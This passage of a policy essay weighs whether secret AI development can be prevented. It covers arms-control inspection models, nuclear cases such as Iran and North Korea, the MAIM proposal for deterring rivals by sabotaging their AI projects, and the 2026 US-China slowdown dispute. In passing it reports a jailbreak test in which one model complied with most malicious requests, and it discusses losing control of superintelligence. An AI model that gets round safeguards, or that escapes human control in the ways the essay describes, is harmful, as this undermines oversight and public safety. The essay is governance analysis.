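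The essay's author replied to the reader that a pause would favour the wrong people, because those who worry least about losing control are the most likely to cheat and the least likely to build the system carefully. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that not every leader has to be convinced. The United States, China, Russia and several other powers could threaten to use force against a government that disagreed, if they believed that their own survival was at stake.

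There is little public evidence of what leaders believe. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked in an interview whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. His answer suggests that a leader can take the danger seriously and still hesitate because of doubts about a rival. Better verification could reduce those doubts.

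### Why governments refuse inspections

Governments usually don't open everything to each other's inspectors, even though inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risk that an inspection thorough enough to expose cheating will also expose military secrets. For example, someone who checks that a base contains no banned weapons will also learn how to attack the base.

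In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Without discounting and the cost of the weapons programme, the first state will keep an agreement if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W

Here λ is the chance that the secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which they can use to reward the first state for complying. W is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than under punishment. The left side is the reward the first state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

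Suppose W is five times S. If the secret work has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period, the other state needs at least a 21% chance of noticing it. If the work has a 10% chance of succeeding, the other state needs at least a 44% chance. So if a state can arm twice as fast, the other state needs about twice the chance of noticing.

A government can raise τ by letting inspectors in, but the more the inspectors see, the better their government would do in a war against the host. An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the host, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

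Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three very different periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in stock, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

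In Iraq during the 1990s, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons work was also responsible for his personal security. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces even after he had stopped building weapons. Coe and Vaynman think this explains his behaviour better than the common view that he wanted Iran to believe he was still armed. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

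The three arms races studied account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries. Three cases are too few to establish how often fear of exposure was the main obstacle to an agreement, but they show that it can block one that would benefit both sides.

The model is also a partial answer to the argument about a prize that ends the game. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, inspectors could watch closely enough to notice cheating as soon as it began. A cheater would then be no further ahead than if there had been no agreement, so the two states could always reach one, however tempting the prize. A huge prize is dangerous mainly when cheating can stay hidden for a while. For AI, this reasoning also assumes that a country that had paused could restart quickly, which would require it to have kept its chips and engineers.

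### Checking without seeing everything

When the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based intermediate-range missiles in 1987, they agreed on a way to verify compliance without exposing all their military secrets. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile plant, the Americans used a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

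AI inspectors would need ways to check for violations without exposing secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that governments want to limit the military uses of a technology without losing its civilian ones. A single data centre might contain a company's model weights, its customers' private data and work for the armed forces. Some of the methods researchers have proposed, such as power meters and AI systems that review code, would reveal much less than an ordinary inspection.

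In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such tools would raise τ without helping the other side in a war, which would make more agreements possible. They might also let governments accept more frequent checks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* instead recommends inspectors who work on site, question employees and examine the hardware. Governments could start these inspections sooner, but the inspectors would see much more.

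Both sides would have to trust the tools. The host would worry that a sensor was secretly collecting something else, and the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with it. A neutral organisation could run the checks, but the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows why a host might not trust one. A sensor in a declared data centre also wouldn't help anyone find an undeclared one. Someone would still have to look inside a military base to confirm that it isn't hiding chips.

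A rival would learn where to aim its missiles even from a list of declared sites. No sensor can remove that risk, and a government that expects an attack will want to keep the list short.

### North Korea, Syria, Libya and Iran

Outsiders discovered secret nuclear work in all four of these countries before any of them had a weapon, but the results were very different.

American officials considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but they feared a war that would devastate Seoul. Instead they negotiated a deal under which North Korea froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power stations. According to Roberts, the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions played an important part in persuading North Korea to agree. The deal stopped plutonium production for eight years. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching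 uranium. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Israel acted much faster against Syria, bombing the reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007, only months after finding it. Syria isn't known to have built another. This is the clearest case of force succeeding, but conditions were unusually favourable. The programme depended on one building, which had not started operating, and Syria was too weak to retaliate.

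Libya gave up its programme voluntarily in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. It handed over its equipment, and the United States lifted sanctions. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was far from having a bomb, so he gave up less than Iran or North Korea would have. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons. A cheater considering confession needs to believe that the other side will keep its promises long afterwards.

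Iran has faced the heaviest military response of the four. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined the campaign. The 12 days of attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites also came under attack in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

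The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but the IAEA lost track of the uranium Iran had already enriched. The agency's last estimate of the stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing started. It can no longer establish the stockpile's size, form or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The uranium was enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and by the agency's usual yardstick it would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

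As of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the IAEA admitted it did not know the Isfahan enrichment plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

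Iran cited security and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme as its reasons for refusing inspections, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran has come under attack twice in nine months, so it has reason to fear that an inspector's report will help somebody choose the next targets. But it would give the same reasons if it were hiding a bomb programme, and outsiders can't tell whether it is without inspections.

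*If Anyone Builds It* cites the strike of June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. The strike is a good precedent for the willingness to use force, but its results are less encouraging, because the attackers destroyed the plants they could see and lost track of the most important material. Hidden AI work could be even harder to destroy, since a copy of a model's weights can survive on storage drives far from the data centre that produced it.

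All four governments knew they might get caught and went ahead anyway, so whatever penalty they expected was too small or too uncertain to deter them. These cases can't show how many other governments were deterred by the risk of a penalty. Three things seem to have affected the outcomes more than how early outsiders found the programme: whether it had a single vulnerable site, whether the country could hit back, and whether the country could gain from a deal. China and the United States could both hit back much harder than North Korea could in 1994.

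### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way for great powers to restrain each other even without a treaty. Each would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that came close to giving its owner control over everyone else. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

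Under MAIM, a government would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally missiles. The proposal is for governments to agree on this order of escalation in advance, share information about their data centres and build them away from cities. Unlike nuclear deterrence, in which countries threaten to retaliate after an attack, MAIM would have governments act beforehand to keep a rival's project from finishing.

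The proposal may have little effect on L, even though it increases p. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes this objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that halting a project loses a country about as much as having it sabotaged. If so, a government may as well try. This is Iklé's "tails we're even," and by the inspection formula, sabotage would have to be almost certain to work for deterrence to hold.

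There are reasons to doubt that sabotage would stop a cheater. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers who notice damage to a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them, though MIRI acknowledges that games are thin evidence. If sabotage only causes delay, a government would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

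Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think AI projects are currently very exposed, with huge buildings, weak security and fragile supply chains. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will be left.

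#### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks suggests treating fully automated AI research as a red line, since a large group of AI systems designing their own successors is the most likely route to superintelligence. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Automation also increases gradually, so a country could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The proposal is also partly circular, because its supporters say the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

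Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most forecasts, such a research effort takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested exactly how devastating it would have to be. This argument is fair for a rare and obvious event like the collapse of a power grid, but less convincing for AI research, which goes on every day in laboratories that a rival can see only partly.

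Poor visibility is especially dangerous when the prize is huge enough to tempt a government to cheat, because its rivals are then tempted to attack on very weak evidence. Suppose a strike would do the attacker harm C, and letting the rival finish would do it harm D. If the strike is sure to work, it is worth carrying out whenever the attacker puts the chance that the rival is about to finish above C/D. If D is a hundred times C, a chance just over 1% is enough.

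AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud service and the United States concludes that it is racing for superintelligence. Each side might also strike first because it expects the other to. Spying could make things worse, since an agent who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, similarly doubts that AI has the clear red lines and good visibility that helped nuclear deterrence work.

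Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that governments would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. They are probably right about an unrestrained race, in which an agreed order of escalation would be better than improvised attacks. But they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. When they wrote, in September 2025, inspectors had already lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and a second war has followed.

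MIRI would keep the threat but move the red line much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or the large data centres that house them. Other governments could then detect a violation more easily and would have longer to negotiate before anyone felt forced to attack, but some of the benefits of AI would be delayed. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer a later red line but accept that better transparency could help governments commit to earlier ones with a wider margin of safety.

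## What each answer implies for governance

If the pessimists are right and somebody will eventually build a dangerous technology in secret whatever other governments sign, those governments still have to decide what to do. They could try to build it first. They could sign an agreement anyway, hoping to make the secret builder slower and easier to catch. They could prepare their hospitals, banks and power grids for the technology's arrival, or ask their scientists not to publish anything that would speed it up. Inevitability alone doesn't determine which choice is best, because that also depends on how much a head start is worth, how long a delay would last and how well people could defend themselves.

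### Keeping a lead

In *2028* (May 2026), the AI company Anthropic argues that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, and describes two possible versions of that year. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in the first version and only a few months ahead in the second. To secure the larger lead, Anthropic wants the American government to stop chip smuggling, close off the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, and deter distillation.

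Anthropic fears that AI would let the Chinese Communist Party automate repression that has so far needed human enforcers. It also doubts that Chinese developers take enough care. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic thinks a close race would make this worse, because companies would release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best if the United States is far ahead.

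This strategy works only if the United States can keep most advanced chips away from China. A verified agreement would also rely on controlling chips, and an export ban has to do so without China's help. Anyone who thinks covert development is inevitable because inspectors could never keep track of chips should therefore doubt export controls too. Keeping a lead is an easier goal, though, because it requires holding back only most of the chips, while an agreement can fail because of the last 1% or 2%.

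A lead gives a country time to be careful, but its government also has to use that time by slowing down. On 26 September, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*. Epoch AI's average for released models was a lead of seven months.

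### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument what supporters of a race to superintelligence usually believe: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. It then asks how such governments would behave.

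A rival that saw the United States about to gain such an advantage would have good reason to attack its data centres or steal its results. The United States could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win. But a premise of the argument for racing is that rivals understand the stakes. A project that size is unlikely to stay secret, and if a rival expects to win, the race must be so close that nobody has time for safety.

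The advantage would also have to come from a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. But people are most likely to lose control of a system during a sudden jump. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so the race might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

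Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the other country is holding back is r, then holding back is worth 10r on average and building is worth 2r + (1 − r), so holding back is better whenever r is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, an agreement could hold even if inspections were very imperfect.

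But a leader who trusted the engineers would give building alone a much higher score. In the paper's example, a government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspectors could change its mind only by lowering its estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10%, or below 1% if its own engineers were 99% sure of keeping control.

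Anthropic's better reply is that it isn't proposing that kind of race. In its paper, Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and that it expects a continuing contest for advantage. Katzke and Futerman agree that preserving a general technological lead need not include a rush to superintelligence. If progress is gradual, a rival has less reason to panic and attack.

But if progress is gradual, a cheater also gains less from a short head start, and the United States risks less by agreeing to slow down. Supporters of a lead are inconsistent if they treat the advantage of being ahead as modest when discussing the danger of war but enormous when discussing a pause. Anthropic seems closer to thinking the advantage is enormous, since it expects transformative AI by 2028 and compares it to a "country of geniuses in a data center".

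### Agreeing on verified limits

An agreement such as the MIRI draft or Plan A depends on dangerous projects staying big enough to find, governments acting when they find one, and inspection methods that both sides trust. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

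Some of this work can start before a treaty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested "embedded evaluators", independent people who would work inside AI companies with access to their internal models, records and messages. A country could require its own companies to admit them, and learn what evaluators miss before relying on them abroad. Governments could also keep their largest training clusters separate from the computers that serve their armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think this would reduce how much an inspection gave away, the problem that Coe and Vaynman found behind so many failed agreements.

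Engineers are already working on verification, and TIME profiled some of them in August 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has made recommendations on it, and on 24 November American and Chinese authors published a joint paper on precedents. Such joint work is useful because each government is likely to distrust a method that only the other side designed.

### Building resilience

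Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on preparing society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Resilience should appeal to anyone who thinks covert development is inevitable, because it doesn't require stopping the builder. The same defences help against a terrorist, an accident and a secret government project. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right about the pace of change, a secret builder would also gain less, since its army and factories would need time to adopt the new system.

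The approach assumes that defenders can keep up and that a society can survive its first failure and learn from it. Software offers some encouragement. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers using a hidden model would now find fewer bugs. But the defenders had a lead because Anthropic chose to release its best model only to selected partners.

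Resilience is much less promising against a pathogen like the one Bostrom imagined, which kills billions after one release, or against a superintelligence that can find weaknesses faster than people can repair them. Someone who expects either threat has to prevent the technology or delay it until the defences exist.

### Mirror life and the case for holding back

Biologists are debating whether to stop short of creating mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet shown to be possible. Many of the molecules of life could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but cells mostly use only one form of each. For example, they build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

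Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), she and 37 other scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either, so it could spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought building one would take at least a decade. They said that nobody should try, and that funders should refuse to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe.

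The scientists who warned about mirror life faced the same dilemma as Bostrom's imaginary Szilard, who couldn't ask for silence without explaining why. They published a detailed account of the danger. This was reasonable because the idea of mirror life was already well known, and the hard part was working out how to make it.

Deciding where research should stop is harder. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines, since the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can already produce some without a mirror organism. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make larger ones much easier to produce, but it would also be a big step towards a mirror bacterium. A limit set well short of a mirror bacterium would rule out some useful medicines, but a later limit would leave less work for anyone who wanted to break it and make one.

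Withholding results assumes that outsiders won't soon reach them independently. If the chance of independent discovery is 10% a year, the rate Clancy considered for important ideas, a secret has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

Mirror life is an unusually good candidate for restraint. It would make a poor weapon, because it could infect the attacker's own population, and a partly built mirror bacterium can't be sold. AI companies, by contrast, reveal what is possible each time they release a model, as OpenAI did with o1. They could still keep a particular method secret, but Plan A relies on public research to let outsiders check what companies are doing, so governments may have to choose between secrecy and outside oversight.

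### The slowdown dispute of 2026

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models. Anton Leicht, who wrote the Carnegie article with Singer, explains that researchers were finding that AI helped them build new models faster and faster, while safety measures kept failing. He thinks a slowdown would require the companies to agree on a standard, find a way to check that everyone met it, and win the government's support. He adds that some companies did not support slowing down, and that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer carried on.

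The government did not offer its support. That Sunday, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium, saying, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) reports that he instead wanted company leaders to meet with lawmakers and find the right balance. Trump called the warnings exaggerated, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that after AI executives met at the White House on 29 September, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

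Johnson's objection and the Free Beacon's case against unilateral disarmament are both about open competition rather than covert development. Johnson's objection is also a reason to seek a moratorium that covers China.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry didn't welcome the idea either, and called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economic development. Chinese commentators already distrusted American motives before the appeal. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that they believed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further.

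Four months before Amodei called for a slowdown, his company published a plan for keeping China up to two years behind. A Chinese official who read both could easily conclude that the slowdown was meant to preserve the gap. Trump also saw the idea as an attempt to hold his country back: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot."

These positions could change. Singer thinks Beijing's may change if Chinese companies start seeing signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

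### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents met in Washington in late September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the September summit they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods.

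In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and in the same interview he said that American companies had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump also spoke against global AI rules at the gathering (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

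None of these commitments limits what either country may build or lets inspectors into a data centre. The military promise concerns how governments use AI, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a human had really made a decision. The incident channel is more useful because a government that noticed a suspicious new data centre, or an AI system attacking its networks, could ask about it before assuming the worst. Regular contact between officials could also make it easier to agree on inspections, though neither president has proposed any.

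Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The independent checks could become verification if governments defined what the checkers may see and are looking for. Without limits on development, though, a country could pass every check and still be racing to develop AI. The compact would also need the support of an American president who opposes global rules.

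### Trade pressure

Peter Salib, a law professor, has proposed using trade pressure to get a deal on AI. A government can apply this pressure gradually and lift it once the other side signs, which makes it less dangerous than sabotage. The pressure works only if the target values the trade more than the AI progress it would give up.

China could push back hard. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. KSL reports that more than a year later, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to an appropriate level. China may also not find the offer of better chips very tempting. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the most advanced Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to develop its own.

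Trade pressure would probably work better on other countries once the United States and China had agreed. Few could afford to lose access to both markets, and Miller's study of nuclear sanctions found that threats work best on governments that depend heavily on the country making them. But no trade penalty would deter a government that expected superintelligence alone to make it rich and safe.

### What a delay could buy

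A few years' delay would be valuable if people used it well. Alexander estimates that three years would be enough to develop Plan A's monitoring equipment and start learning how cheaters might evade it. Software developers could use existing models to repair their code, and researchers could study how to control current AI systems before anyone built stronger ones. Hidden chips would also wear out. But people would have to wait longer for new medicines and other benefits more advanced AI might provide, which would be a large loss if the danger turned out to be small.

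Whether a pause gives a rival the lead depends on how fast the rival keeps working. If the countries that pause are L years ahead at the normal pace of progress, and the rival works at a fraction k of that pace, the rival catches up after L/k years.

| Rival's speed during the pause | Starting 7 months behind | Starting 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 7 months | 18 months |
| One-quarter | 2.3 years | 6 years |
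| One-tenth | 5.8 years | 15 years |
| One forty-first | 24 years | 62 years |

The top row is the case Johnson described, in which China keeps going while the United States stops. The United States could then lose its lead if it paused for more than seven months, or more than eighteen by Trump's estimate. The bottom row uses the earlier estimate for a project that has 500,000 hidden chips and copies nothing from other developers.

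A secret project in the country that is ahead doesn't have to catch up, so it takes the lead as soon as the others stop. At one-tenth of normal speed, it would gain about four months of normal progress during a three-year pause. That might not matter much if AI improves gradually, but it could be decisive if the project was only a few months from automating AI research when the pause began.

A pause that covers only large training runs can make later cheating easier, because algorithms would keep improving and cheaters could train at smaller sites that are harder to find. Inspectors would then need better tools, or the pause would have to cover research on algorithms too.
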